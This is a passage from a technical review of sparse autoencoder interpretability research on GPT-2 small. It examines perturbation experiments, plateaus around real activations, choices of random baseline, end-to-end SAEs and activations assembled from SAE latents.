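Lindsey compared perturbations of SAE latents with other perturbations of similar size, including isotropic random ones. He thought the isotropic comparison was arguably weak because an SAE learns to reconstruct activations, so its latents, unlike a random vector, probably lie in the dimensions that matter most to the model. He therefore added a control he considered stronger, although Lee and Heimersheim group his baseline with Gurnee's as isotropic. He concluded that the model responds to latents "significantly more than would be expected by chance" and described their directions as high-leverage "levers" on its output. Anthropic asks readers in its introduction to treat such results like those a colleague shares for a few minutes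 at a lab meeting.

Lee and Heimersheim note that ablating a feature had a much greater effect than doubling it. A threshold would explain this. Suppose a feature has strength 1 and the next layer's response depends only on whether that strength is above 0.5. Ablation changes the response because it lowers the strength to 0, but doubling the strength to 2 leaves it above the threshold.

But Lindsey measured the loss, which allows a simpler explanation. The loss rises only when the model gives a lower probability to the word that comes next. Suppose a latent is active on French text and the next word is French. Ablating the latent removes evidence for the correct word, whereas doubling it strengthens that evidence. Both could change the predictions by the same amount, but only ablation would raise the loss. The asymmetry is therefore poor evidence for thresholds. Lee and Heimersheim suspect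 that it is also linked to the large effect they found when a perturbation subtracts the base activation.

The experiment was also not designed to detect a plateau. It used two fixed changes per latent, not a range of sizes, and the model had only one layer left in which to suppress an error. Heimersheim and Mendel point out that Lindsey also didn't compare single latents with combinations of them. The "red square" latent described earlier would therefore pass his test easily, since ablating it would probably do more damage than a random change of the same size. His result supports the claim that latents affect what the model does, but it can't show that the model uses them as units.

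### Plateaus around real activations

Heimersheim and Mendel presented their July 2024 study as an interim report. Heimersheim ran the experiments at Apollo Research, with advice from Mendel, and asked readers to point out any trivial explanations he had missed. He used GPT-2 small and prompted it with 10-token sequences from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. He perturbed the residual stream at the last token only, just before the second of the model's twelve layers, and compared the final predictions and late-layer activations with those from the unperturbed run.

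In the first experiment, he used two kinds of base activations. Some were real, recorded while the model processed a prompt. Others were covariance-matched random activations, which he drew from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. He perturbed both kinds in random directions, either along a straight line or by rotating the activation at constant length.

Rotating a real activation barely changed the KL divergence until the rotation reached about 40°, whereas rotating a random activation raised it immediately. The model therefore tolerates substantial disturbances to real activations, but not to all vectors with similar statistics.

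The threshold model from the previous section can produce a plateau of about this length. In the example with ten features present, if we rotate the activation towards a random direction, the interference on absent features stays at the same level, but the readings on the present features fall to $\cos\theta$ on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.11.

| Rotation | Average reading on a present feature | Features lost out of ten, threshold 0.5 | Features lost out of ten, threshold 0.6 |
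|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.004 | 0.07 |
| 40° | 0.77 | 0.07 | 0.6 |
| 50° | 0.64 | 0.9 | 3.5 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 5 | 8 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the layer loses almost no features when perturbed by up to 40° and half of them by 60°. This apparent support for the theory deserves little weight because the result depends on the threshold and the number of features. Raising the threshold to 0.6 shortens the plateau by about ten degrees. With the 100 or so features that Heimersheim and Mendel assume, the threshold layer fails even without a perturbation, so there is no plateau to measure.

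The simple model predicts a plateau around the random starting points too, but Heimersheim found none. One possible reason is that these covariance-matched vectors are largest in the directions in which real activations vary most, so they may contain a moderate amount of many features at once. Many readings would then be close to their thresholds, and small changes would have an immediate effect. The experiment did not test this explanation.

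Heimersheim acknowledged that the result might only mean that GPT-2 behaves strangely when its activations are unlike those it normally produces. Lawrence Chan raised a broader objection, saying he would expect plateaus around ordinary activations in any model that behaves correctly on ordinary text.

### Perturbing towards another real activation

The second experiment kept real base activations and varied the perturbation direction. Heimersheim compared the direction towards an unrelated prompt's activation, which he used as a substitute for a feature direction, with the direction towards a covariance-matched random activation. He had also tried isotropic random directions, but he considered them a poor baseline because the model was much less sensitive to them.

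The response began earlier when the perturbation pointed toward another real activation, whether the perturbation was straight or rotating. Heimersheim and Mendel report qualitatively similar curves for other prompts. The perturbation size at which the KL divergence passed 0.5 separated the two kinds of direction reasonably well, though less clearly than the curves appeared to. (If the undisturbed model were certain of the next token, a KL divergence of 0.5 would mean that the perturbed model gave that token a probability of about 61%.) Heimersheim said the clearer separation in the curves might be an optical illusion.

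His explanation, given earlier, was that the difference between two real activations is concentrated in relatively few features, while a random perturbation is spread over many. About 100 features are active on each prompt, so the difference involves around 200, about half of them with a negative sign.

This explanation has two difficulties. First, the calculation in the previous section suggests that a difference between activations is still too spread out for an early response. Second, Heimersheim reported that random directions fed into an SAE activated anywhere from 10 to 20,000 latents, with a peak at around 30. By that count, a typical random direction is no more spread out than a real activation. He reasonably doubted that the SAE's encoder was the right tool for this purpose, because an encoder can set small readings to zero, so the count leaves out the weak, widely spread changes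 that his explanation relies on.

The third experiment looked for local optima of sensitivity, meaning directions that become less sensitive when tilted slightly. Heimersheim used one direction towards a real activation and two random directions as the corners of a triangle, with the points inside representing intermediate directions. At each point, he rotated the base activation until the KL divergence passed 0.5 and recorded the angle. The angle appeared to be smallest at the corner with the real activation. As a check, he repeated the procedure with three random directions, where no corner should stand out.

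This is weak evidence of an optimum, as he explained. The triangle includes tilts towards only two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions. If the direction towards a real activation is a mixture of about 100 features, there should be about 100 dimensions of tilts that make it more sensitive by concentrating it on some of those features. A random tilt mostly misses them, because on average only about 13% of its squared length lies in a given 100-dimensional subspace. The triangle also includes no tilts away from the random directions. The real activation's corner would be the most sensitive whenever sensitivity falls steadily from that corner to two less sensitive ones, so the result adds little to the second experiment.

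### Predictions for SAE latents

None of these experiments used SAE latents, but Heimersheim and Mendel predicted that latents would show the same signs of error correction if they are the kind of features the theory describes.

The first prediction is that adding or removing a few latents from a real activation should produce another valid combination of features, with a plateau around it as real activations have. Heimersheim and Mendel expected this to hold for small edits. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) soon tried a more ambitious version, building activations out of latents, and found that they lacked these plateaus.

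Heimersheim and Mendel also predicted that single latents would be sensitive directions. They expected a push along one latent to have an effect similar to a push towards another real activation, and to leave the plateau earlier than a push spread over several latents. They were fairly confident about single latents because Lindsey had already found latents to be more sensitive than random directions. The comparison with several latents is more informative. Suppose two orthogonal features each have a threshold at 0.5. A push along one of them crosses the threshold at a length of 0.5. A push along an equal mixture is split between the two features, so it crosses their thresholds only at a length of $0.5\sqrt2$, or about 0.71. An experiment might well detect this 41% difference in length.

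The strictest prediction is that a latent should be a local maximum of sensitivity. A smaller push should be enough to have an effect along the latent than along a mix of 99% of the latent and a small amount of another direction. This test could expose the "red square" latent as a combination of two features. If the model processes colour and shape separately, tilting the push from "red square" towards "red" concentrates it on one feature. The response then starts at a smaller push, so "red square" is not a local maximum.

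The effect would be hard to measure for small tilts. In the threshold example, a push with 99% of its length along a feature has to be only about 1% longer than a push along the feature to cross the threshold. The experimenter would also have to try tilts in many directions, for the same reason that two were not enough in the triangle experiment.

If the prediction held, researchers could use it to find features as well as to check existing latents. They could search for the most sensitive directions on a single prompt, without training an SAE on a large body of text. Heimersheim and Mendel compared this to an existing method that optimises directions for their effect on later layers to find steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour when added to its activations. They also hoped that studying combinations of latents might distinguish basic features from composite ones and indicate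 how many features a model has.

These predictions used the direction towards another real activation as an example of how a mixture of true features behaves. In September 2024, Heimersheim wrote in a note added to the report that he was less confident in the sensitive-direction results. His work with Lee suggested that the choice of baseline might largely explain the difference between real and random directions, because both kinds of direction had included subtracting the base activation. He did not withdraw the plateau result there, which came from changing the starting point rather than the direction.

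## Choosing a fair random direction, September and October 2024

Heimersheim added that note because of experiments with Daniel Lee on what "random" should mean in a perturbation test. A result of "more sensitive than random" is hard to interpret without knowing how the random directions were drawn. A perturbation's length alone is a poor guide to its effect. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) found in *Features that Make a Difference* that the effect of a perturbation on a language model's loss can vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on its direction.

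### Why isotropic directions are an easy baseline

Suppose activations have 100 dimensions. They vary with a standard deviation of 10 along ten of these dimensions and 1 along the other 90. The ten dimensions account for 1,000 of the total variance of 1,090, or 92%. Suppose also that only those ten affect later layers.

An isotropic random direction has on average a tenth of its squared length in the ten dimensions, so a push of length $\alpha$ moves the part of the activation that the model uses by about $0.32\alpha$. A direction drawn with the covariance of the activations has about 90% of its squared length there, so the same push moves that part by about $0.95\alpha$. The isotropic push has to be three times as long to have the same effect. For small pushes of equal length, the KL divergences differ by the square of that ratio, a factor of about nine.

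This example contains no features, yet arbitrary vectors within the ten dimensions would beat isotropic directions. Lindsey's own doubts about the isotropic comparison were therefore justified.

The bias might also go in the opposite direction in some settings. *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification* (2026), which examines attempts to suppress personal information with SAE latents, raises the concern that isotropic directions disrupt predictions *more* because they are nearly orthogonal to the local activations. Its control keeps the position and size of each edit but uses the decoder directions of 20 other latents from the same SAE. This is a good test of whether the chosen latent is special within its SAE, but it can't show whether the SAE's latents as a group match features.

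### The base activation inside the direction

Heimersheim and Mendel had avoided isotropic directions by pushing from the base activation $x$ towards a target $y$, which was either a real activation or a covariance-matched random one. Lee and Heimersheim noticed a flaw in this. The direction is $y - x$, so it contains minus the base activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\frac{y-x}{\lVert y-x\rVert} = (1-t)\,x + t\,y, \qquad t = \frac{\alpha}{\lVert y-x\rVert}$$

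Two real activations at layer 6 are 81.59 apart on average. At that distance, a push of 40 toward $y$ removes about half of the base activation, a push of 81.59 removes all of it, and a push of 101 leaves it with a coefficient of $-0.24$. Every feature of the original prompt fades as the push adds more of $y$. If the predictions change, one can't tell whether the model responded to what the push added or to what it removed.

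The erased part is large. Let $x = \mu + a$ and $y = \mu + b$, where $\mu$ is the mean activation. If $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal and equally long, roughly as expected for unrelated activations, then half the squared length of $y - x = b - a$ lies along $-a$. An isotropic direction has almost no component along $-a$, and a latent's decoder direction need not have one either.

Lee and Heimersheim therefore replaced the base activation in the subtraction with another sampled activation and called the result a mixture. In the table, $r$ is an isotropic random vector, $c$ stands for covariance-matched random activations, and $y$ stands for real activations other than the base. Each direction is scaled to length one before use.

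| Direction | Formula before scaling | Covariance of real activations | Erases the base activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | $r$ | No | No |
| Covariance-matched difference | $c - x$ | Yes | Yes |
| Covariance-matched mixture | $c_1 - c_2$ | Yes | No |
| Real difference | $y - x$ | Yes | Yes |
| Real mixture | $y_1 - y_2$ | Yes | No |

Under the linear representation hypothesis, the bias cancels in a real mixture and leaves a combination of feature directions:

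$$y_1 - y_2 \approx \sum_i \big[f_i(y_1) - f_i(y_2)\big]\, d_i$$

A covariance-matched mixture has the same average (zero) and covariance as the mixture of real activations, but is otherwise featureless noise. Comparing the two tests whether the model responds to anything about real activations beyond their covariance. In 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim still used differences between random real activations as their strictest baseline without features.

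### What changed with the new baselines

Lee and Heimersheim perturbed GPT-2 small's activations just before layer 6, at every position in about 2 million tokens of OpenWebText. The perturbations ranged in length from 0 to 101. They later repeated the comparison of baselines on 15 million tokens and got the same result.

For both real and covariance-matched activations, difference directions changed the predictions more than mixtures did, so erasing the base activation clearly matters. In a longer post on the experiments, Daniel Lee (2024) reports the same pattern at layer 2, much closer to where Heimersheim and Mendel had intervened, but the gap there was very small when he measured the L2 distance between late-layer activations instead of the KL divergence. The flaw may therefore have mattered less in the original experiments than the layer 6 results suggest.

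Covariance-matched mixtures had a much larger effect than isotropic directions, as expected from the 100-dimensional example. Real differences also had a larger effect than covariance-matched differences, reproducing Heimersheim and Mendel's finding. But real mixtures barely differed from covariance-matched mixtures. Lee and Heimersheim concluded that subtracting the base activation to form the direction had probably influenced the earlier finding.

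This conclusion needs some care, because both original directions subtracted the base activation, and a component common to both can't by itself explain why one has a stronger effect. It could do so in combination with the rest of the push. A push towards a real target ends at an activation that the model might produce for some other text, with quite different predictions, whereas a mixture adds pieces of two other activations to the original.

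The near-tie between the mixtures is also less surprising than it looks. For a short push, the KL divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\alpha^2\, d^\top F d$$

where the matrix $F$ describes the model's local sensitivity at the base activation. If one averages this over many directions $d$ that do not depend on the base activation, the result depends only on the average of $dd^\top$. The two mixtures have the same covariance, so their averages should be almost equal for short pushes even if the model has features. (They may differ a little because each direction is scaled to length one.) Lee observed that late-layer activations change in proportion to the length of a short push, which is the condition under which this formula applies.

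Longer pushes are more informative because thresholds would matter there, and the mixtures stayed close at those lengths too. But a real mixture is as spread out as the real differences were, so it represents a feature poorly. Subtracting the activation also drives features absent from the prompt to negative strengths, which a threshold would ignore. Lee suspected that negative features have little meaning for the model and might help explain the small gap. The result therefore removes most of the support that Heimersheim and Mendel's directional experiments gave to feature-specific sensitivity, but it is not strong evidence against such sensitivity.

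In November 2024, Olmo and colleagues got a different result with another measure. They computed how steeply GPT-2's loss changes in a given direction at the unperturbed activation. From layer 3 onwards, the slope was significantly larger along differences between real activations than along either isotropic or covariance-adjusted random directions. They took this as evidence that the model is especially sensitive along feature directions. The slope of the loss is a different quantity from the average KL divergence over a range of lengths, and it isn't clear which difference in method explains the disagreement. The threshold theory predicts a plateau at the unperturbed activation rather than a steep slope.

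### SAE reconstruction errors revisited

Lee and Heimersheim also repeated Gurnee's experiment with the mixtures. Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction did about as much damage as moving it the same distance along a mixture. At layer 6, the damage was nearly equal for SAEs across a range of L0 values. At other layers, the reconstruction sometimes did less damage than the covariance-matched mixture and sometimes more. Lee did not know whether this variation came from the baseline, the SAEs or something peculiar to certain layers.

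The errors therefore looked "pathological" mostly because of the baseline. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* summarizes the effect as disappearing, which is a bit too strong given the variation between layers. Changing the baseline also doesn't change how much damage the errors do. If an SAE's errors are as harmful as equally long mixtures, the SAE is no better than chance at confining its errors to directions that the model ignores.

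A mixture isn't a perfect match for a reconstruction error either, because the error also removes some of the base activation. If rescaling the reconstruction around the mean would not improve it, the share of the error's squared length that points along $-a$ equals the share of the activation's squared length (also measured from the mean) that the SAE fails to reconstruct. For an SAE that misses 10%, that share of the error is also 10%, compared with 50% for a difference direction. The mismatch is probably small for accurate SAEs and more serious for very sparse ones.

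GPT-2's response to SAE reconstructions suggests that they are fairly normal activations. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, also from September 2024, reports plateaus around reconstructions similar to those around the model's own activations. GPT-2 responded slightly less to a push towards a reconstruction than to a push towards the original activation, which suggests that reconstructions lose a modest amount of information.

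*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) examined the content of SAE errors for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. It found that a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error, though the share ranges from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. The rest, the nonlinear error, might come from the SAE itself and not from features it hasn't learned yet. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, adding either part of the error back to the reconstruction reduced the loss roughly in proportion to the part's size. This makes it unlikely that a small, unusually harmful component causes most of the damage. It also fits Lee and Heimersheim's result that the damage was about what one would expect from the length of the error and the covariance of the activations.

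Larger SAEs may not solve the problem. In the middle layers that *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* studied, the nonlinear error stayed about constant as the SAEs grew at a fixed L0. A stronger encoder reduced total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Training on a narrower subject helps with the linear part. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) found that SAEs trained on clinical text left smaller errors, with less linearly predictable structure, than the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs. This would make sense if much of the linear error consists of features that a general SAE has no room for.

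Some of the damage is easy to avoid. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, added the KL divergence of the model's predictions to the training objective for only the last 25 million tokens. This closed 20 to 50% of the gap in loss between the original model and the model running on reconstructions. Other kinds of fine-tuning gave similar gains, but combining them did not add the gains together, so Karvonen suggests that they all correct the same source of error. Some of the SAEs' scores on supervised benchmarks rose and others fell, so a reconstruction that better preserves the model's predictions doesn't necessarily have better latents.

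### Perturbing along latents

To test latents directly, Lee and Heimersheim pushed along their decoder directions. They chose latents at random from those that were alive but not active in the sequence. (For these SAEs, a latent counts as alive if it is active at least once in 500,000 training tokens.)

All the types of latent tested had a greater effect than isotropic random directions. Latents from some SAEs also had a greater effect than the covariance-matched mixture, but latents from others had a smaller one. Lindsey's term "levers" therefore still describes what latents can do, but whether they have more effect than random directions depends on the SAE when those directions reflect the covariance of the activations.

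The clearest pattern was that latents from sparser SAEs had more effect. Lee pointed out that this may be because their latents align better with the directions in which activations vary most, and not because sparser SAEs find better features. Under the formula for short pushes, this alignment would be enough to explain the pattern, because a set of latents will have a high average effect if its directions cluster in the sensitive part of the space, even if no single latent is more sensitive than its neighbours.

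Larger effects may also go with worse latents. Shi and colleagues cite work by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso in which SAEs with too low an L0 learn mixtures of correlated features. The "red square" latent is one such mixture. Pushing along it affects both colour and shape, so it could easily alter the predictions more than a change in colour alone. Ranking SAEs by the average effect of their latents might therefore favour the ones that merge features.

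### End-to-end SAEs

An ordinary (or "local") SAE can devote many latents to variation that doesn't affect the model's output. Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case from work by Dan Braun and colleagues. At one place in a model, ablating the direction of highest variance had practically no effect after the first token position, yet a local SAE had 593 latents for it. Such directions are also a problem for the mixture baseline, because a covariance-matched vector will tend to have a large component along them. Matching the covariance therefore doesn't guarantee that a perturbation changes anything the model uses.

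End-to-end SAEs are meant to fix this problem with local ones. Braun and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on what happens to the model's output when the reconstruction replaces the activation. If $y$ is the model's original next-token distribution and $\hat y$ is its distribution after the replacement, the objective, as *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) writes it, is

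$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat y, y)$$

together with a constraint or penalty that keeps the latents sparse. The inert direction above got only two latents in an end-to-end SAE. One danger is that the reconstruction might produce the right output by sending the model through a different computation. A second version, which Lee and Heimersheim call e2e+ds, therefore also penalizes reconstruction errors in later layers.

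Lee and Heimersheim compared three SAEs with similar sparsity at layer 6, which they chose because Braun and colleagues' main results were there. The local SAE had an L0 of 30.9, the end-to-end SAE 27.5 and the e2e+ds SAE 31.4. The end-to-end SAE's latents had the least effect, although one would expect end-to-end training to find especially influential latents. For short pushes, the local SAE's latents had more effect than the e2e+ds SAE's, but the gap shrank as the pushes got longer.

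Their explanation is that the end-to-end latents are more isotropic. Training on the output alone doesn't require $\hat x$ to be close to $x$. The SAE can lower the KL divergence by using parts of the space that real activations rarely occupy, and perturbations into those parts have little effect. Lee said this may be the opposite of what one wants from SAE features. He and Heimersheim were unsure how far the explanation applies to e2e+ds SAEs.

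The reconstruction errors support this account. End-to-end reconstructions lie far from the original activation but change the model's predictions little. When Lee and Heimersheim extended the error directions, the KL divergence for end-to-end SAEs stayed low until a length of about 50 and then rose sharply, while for local SAEs it stayed close to the mixture curve. This is roughly what one would expect if training had made the model's response small at the reconstruction but not further along the same line.

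The comparison may be unfair to end-to-end SAEs, because they preserve more of the model's performance at a given L0. If the SAEs were matched on performance instead, the end-to-end SAE could have a lower L0, which was associated with stronger effects. Olmo and colleagues tried a compromise that keeps the reconstruction objective but chooses which latents are active partly by their estimated effect on the loss. At layer 7 of GPT-2 small, pushing along these latents raised the probability of their associated tokens over five times as much, on average, as pushing along latents from an otherwise similar SAE. Taking the output into account can therefore produce more influential latents. But because the method selects for influence, this result isn't independent evidence that the latents are features.

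### What an average over tokens leaves out

Lee and Heimersheim assumed that directions with greater functional importance would change the output more on average. They acknowledged that a mean might oversimplify, since the theory makes predictions about the shape of each curve. Suppose one latent in ten matches a feature and produces a KL divergence of 2 at some length, while the rest do nothing. The mean is 0.2, the same as if every latent had an effect of 0.2. Averaging curves that jump at different lengths also produces a smooth ramp, which hides the thresholds. When Lee and Heimersheim looked at some individual curves, both mixtures generally had more effect than isotropic directions, but the pattern was less clear than in the averages.

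Using inactive latents suits the prediction that a new feature should appear once a perturbation crosses a threshold, but it means adding concepts that may make no sense in the context. Lee says, without giving the data, that active latents generally showed the same relation between L0 and effect. All these results come from GPT-2 small, mostly from one layer.

The study also had no positive control. The mixtures show roughly how strongly GPT-2 responds to directions that are not single features, but nobody had a known feature direction to compare the latents with. Lee listed finding one as future work. Without one, if a latent only matches the mixture baseline, it might not correspond to a feature, or features might not stand out on this measure.

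## Activations assembled from SAE latents, September 2024

Lee and Heimersheim had no known feature direction to compare latents with. A test on whole activations avoids this problem, because the model's own activations can serve as the standard. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giorgi Giglemiani, Nora Petrova, Chatrik Singh Mangat, Jett Janiak and Stefan Heimersheim (2024) assembled vectors from SAE latents and checked whether GPT-2 small responds to them as it does to real activations, which it should if latents are the model's units.

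Giglemiani and colleagues tested what they call the "bag of SAE latents" hypothesis, that an activation is just a list of active latents and their strengths, with no further structure among them. If so, any list with a realistic number of latents at realistic strengths should decode to a vector that behaves like a real activation. Heimersheim and Mendel had predicted plateaus only after small edits, whereas Giglemiani and colleagues replaced every latent.

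### Three recipes

Each recipe starts by encoding a real activation with an SAE. In activations that the SAE reconstructs well, about 21 latents are active on average. The strongest, or top, latent accounts for about 49% of the total latent activation and the next for about 10%. The recipes keep the strengths of the active latents but assign them to different latents.

The crudest recipe picks the new latents at random. The sparsity-matched recipe replaces each latent with one of the ten most similar to it in sparsity, which is how rarely a latent is active across a body of text.

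The structured recipe also copies some of the geometry:

1. Find the top latent of the real activation and list the 100 latents closest to it in sparsity, leaving out any that are never active.
2. From these, choose the latent whose cosine similarity with the original top latent is closest to 0.42. This is the average cosine similarity between two real activations, measured from the SAE's decoder bias. The chosen latent becomes the new top latent and takes over the old one's strength.
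3. For every other active latent, compute its cosine similarity with the original top latent. Replace it with a latent that has the same cosine similarity with the new top latent, again keeping the strength.
4. Decode the result.

Step 3 reproduces relationships among the latents within one activation. Step 2 controls how similar the new activation is to the original. The experiment perturbs that original activation, so step 2 affects how far the perturbation has to go.

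### Perturbing towards assembled activations

For the sensitivity test, Giglemiani and colleagues used Heimersheim and Mendel's set-up and pushed real activations towards various targets in 100 steps of length 0.5. They did this 1,000 times for each kind of target. At each step they measured the L2 distance between the perturbed and unperturbed activations after the final layer, and recorded the step at which this distance rose most steeply.

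| Target | Mean step of steepest change | Standard deviation | KS statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 41.1 | 10.4 | 0 |
| Covariance-matched random activation | 52.5 | 10.2 | 0.45 |
| Sparsity-matched latents | 49.6 | 13.3 | 0.28 |
| Structured latents | 43.5 | 12.8 | 0.11 |

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic compares each whole distribution of steps with the one for real targets. Let $F(n)$ be the share of perturbations whose steepest change comes at or before step $n$. The statistic is the largest gap between the two shares:

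$$D = \max_n \big|F_{\text{real}}(n) - F_{\text{other}}(n)\big|$$

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. A value of 0.45 means that at some step, the share of perturbations past their steepest change differs by 45 percentage points between the two kinds. With 1,000 perturbations of each kind, a value above 0.06 would occur by chance only about one time in twenty. The structured targets are therefore close to real ones but measurably different.

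Giglemiani and colleagues concluded that real activations are not bags of latents and that relationships between latents matter. All these directions also have the flaw that Lee and Heimersheim identified, because each is computed by subtracting the base activation. The conclusion about structure has a more specific problem, which appears after controlling for distance.

### How distance affects the result

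A fixed step of 0.5 covers a larger share of the distance to a nearby target than to a distant one. In an appendix, Giglemiani and colleagues therefore repeated the test with relative steps, so that step 50 is always halfway from the base activation to the target. For real targets, the steepest change usually came between steps 30 and 70. They suggest that the model treats the target's contribution as noise below 30% and what is left of the base activation as noise above 70%.

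One can estimate the average distance to each kind of target by dividing the length of the push at the steepest change by the fraction of the route covered in the relative test. For real and random targets this gives about 40, which matches the distance Giglemiani and colleagues report, so the estimate seems reasonable.

| Target | KS, fixed steps | Mean step, relative | KS, relative steps | Estimated distance |
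|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 51.7 | 0 | 40 |
| Covariance-matched random activation | 0.44 | 64.9 | 0.62 | 40 |
| Random latents | 0.39 | 55.3 | 0.19 | 46 |
| Sparsity-matched latents | 0.31 | 57.1 | 0.27 | 44 |
| Structured latents | 0.11 | 55.7 | 0.22 | 39 |
| Structured latents, without the 0.42 condition | 0.31 | 54.5 | 0.17 | 46 |

When the steps are relative, random latents score 0.19 in the appendix's figures, closer to real activations than structured latents at 0.22 or sparsity-matched latents at 0.27. This contradicts the appendix text, according to which both other recipes outperform random latents. The difference between 0.19 and 0.22 is too small to matter, because the paper's two fixed-step figures for sparsity-matched latents, 0.28 and 0.31, differ by as much. But random selection, the crudest recipe, is at least as good as the structured recipe and probably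 better than the sparsity-matched one.

The last row of the table helps explain why the structured recipe succeeds with fixed steps. The version in that row chooses the top latent by sparsity alone but still copies the relationships within the activation. Its fixed-step score rises from 0.11 to 0.31, the same as for sparsity-matched latents. With relative steps, it has the best score. The good result in the main test therefore came from the condition that placed the target at a realistic distance from the base activation. Two activations of equal length are 31% further apart at a cosine similarity of 0 than at 0.42.

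This removes most of the sensitivity test's support for the claim about structure. One measure still favours the claim, the earliest step at which the slope of the curve differed from its initial value by more than 10%. With relative steps, this was 0.17 for the structured recipe and 0.37 for the sparsity-matched recipe. Giglemiani and colleagues give no figure for random latents, though the other results suggest that is the comparison to check. With relative steps, the two recipes differ only slightly in KL divergence and in a measure based on the area under the curve.

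The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that even carelessly chosen latents seem to resemble what the model uses more than covariance-matched noise does. With relative steps, the mean for every latent-built target lies between 54 and 58, much closer to real activations than to random ones. This comparison too needs repeating without subtracting the base activation.

### Plateaus around assembled activations

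The plateau test instead uses the assembled vector as the starting point. Giglemiani and colleagues started from real activations, covariance-matched random activations, sparsity-matched latents and structured latents, and pushed each towards a random activation. They again ran 1,000 perturbations and recorded the step at which the L2 distance after the final layer passed 20. A later step means a flatter plateau.

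Real activations were the least sensitive to perturbation. Structured activations were about as sensitive as random points, and sparsity-matched ones were more sensitive still. Structured activations had nearly matched real ones in the main sensitivity test, but they did not here. This makes sense if the earlier match came mainly from the condition on the distance between base and target, which can't help when the structured activation is itself the base.

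Differences in vector length may explain part of the failure. Latents that are active together in real activations tend to point in similar directions, which makes their sum longer. Giglemiani and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of 0.29 between these latents, and 0.18 with the top latent. With 21 latents in the proportions given above, the sum is about 0.65 times the total latent activation. If the replacements were orthogonal to one another, the sum would be 0.51 times the total, or about a fifth shorter. If they preserved only the original latents' similarities to the top latent, as the structured recipe is meant to do, it would be 0.59 times the total.

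GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it, so a perturbation of a given length disturbs a shorter vector more. The three kinds of vector rank in the same order by estimated length as by plateau. The effect of length is probably moderate, because the estimates leave out the decoder bias, which is the same in every case. Rotating the activations at constant length and measuring the angle would show how much of the difference between plateaus remains.

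SAE reconstruction error explains little of the failure, because reconstructions of real activations also have plateaus. With fixed steps, perturbations towards reconstructions had their steepest change at step 41.5 on average, compared with 41.1 for perturbations towards the original activations. The KS statistic was only 0.02 with fixed steps and 0.11 with relative steps. A sum of latents can therefore have a plateau, provided it contains the right latents in the right amounts.

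This is weaker evidence for the latents than it may seem. An accurate reconstruction is close to a real activation, so it is probably on that activation's plateau. Any other set of directions that reconstructed the activation equally well would pass the same check, even if those directions don't correspond to features of the model.

### Wrong latents or impossible combinations

Under the bag-of-latents hypothesis, latents are the model's units and can occur in any combination. The missing plateaus could mean that either claim is false.

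If the SAE has learned latents for "red square" and "blue circle" while the model uses separate features for colour and shape, swapping latents changes several features at once, by uncontrolled amounts. The decoded vector may then contain many features at partial strength. A similar mix of partial features may also be why covariance-matched random activations lack plateaus.

Alternatively, the latents could match features perfectly, but the assembled activations could still combine features that never occur together. This is especially likely just before the second layer, where Giglemiani and colleagues intervened, because the residual stream there consists of a token embedding, a position embedding and the output of a single layer. A real activation represents one token at one position, but a vector built from 21 independently chosen latents may contain parts of several tokens, or a position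 that doesn't match the prompt.

A latent's activation strength can also depend on which other latents are active. A commenter on *Broken Latents*, a post about latents that occur together, describes an example from a study of GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B. Some latents represent days of the week, such as "Monday", and another is active when the token begins with a space. When a day latent and the space latent are both active, they split the activation strength roughly equally. Swapping the latents separately while keeping the strengths would break this pattern. The two explanations can also overlap, because latents that split their strength this way may not be separate units of the model.

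The simplest threshold theory does not predict that impossible combinations will fail, because with random feature directions they produce no more interference than any others. Predicting failure requires assuming, as with the random starting points, that the model's feature directions are arranged around what occurs in text. For example, directions might overlap heavily where this does no harm. Suppose an absent feature overlaps by 0.25 with each of two features that never occur together. In real text its reading from these two never exceeds 0.25, but in an assembled activation containing both at strength 1 it reaches 0.5, the threshold used in the earlier examples. The failed test is therefore evidence against the joint assumption that the latents are correct and the features are randomly arranged, but not against the latents being correct.

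Later work confirms that latents do not combine freely, though it did not measure plateaus. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) compared the latents active on a noun with and without adjectives before it, using 200 sequences of increasingly specific phrases. Typically, 20 to 60% of the noun's latents switched off when adjectives were added. They had expected these latents to stay active while new ones joined them, since a yellow shovel is still a shovel. The trends were broadly similar across several SAE types and models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

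In an artificial setting with known features, Bolik and colleagues found that sufficiently wide SAEs did combine latents as expected. They argue that interference is unlikely to explain the size of the loss in the language models. Specific latents displacing general ones doesn't seem to be the main cause either, because SAEs designed to reduce that problem showed the same trends. If adding one compatible adjective changes the set of latents this much, replacing 21 latents independently will almost certainly produce sets that no text would. But the result doesn't show whether the model's own features change in this way or whether the SAE represents stable features inconsistently.

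### An experiment that could separate them

One could separate the two explanations by assembling combinations that are known to be possible. For example, one could take the latents from real activations for prompts that mention a red square, a blue square and a blue circle, use them to assemble an activation for a red circle, and compare its plateau with the one around the real activation for a matching prompt. If the assembled activation has a similar plateau while unlikely combinations of the same latents do not, the combinations are the problem. If even possible combinations fail, the latents are the most likely cause.

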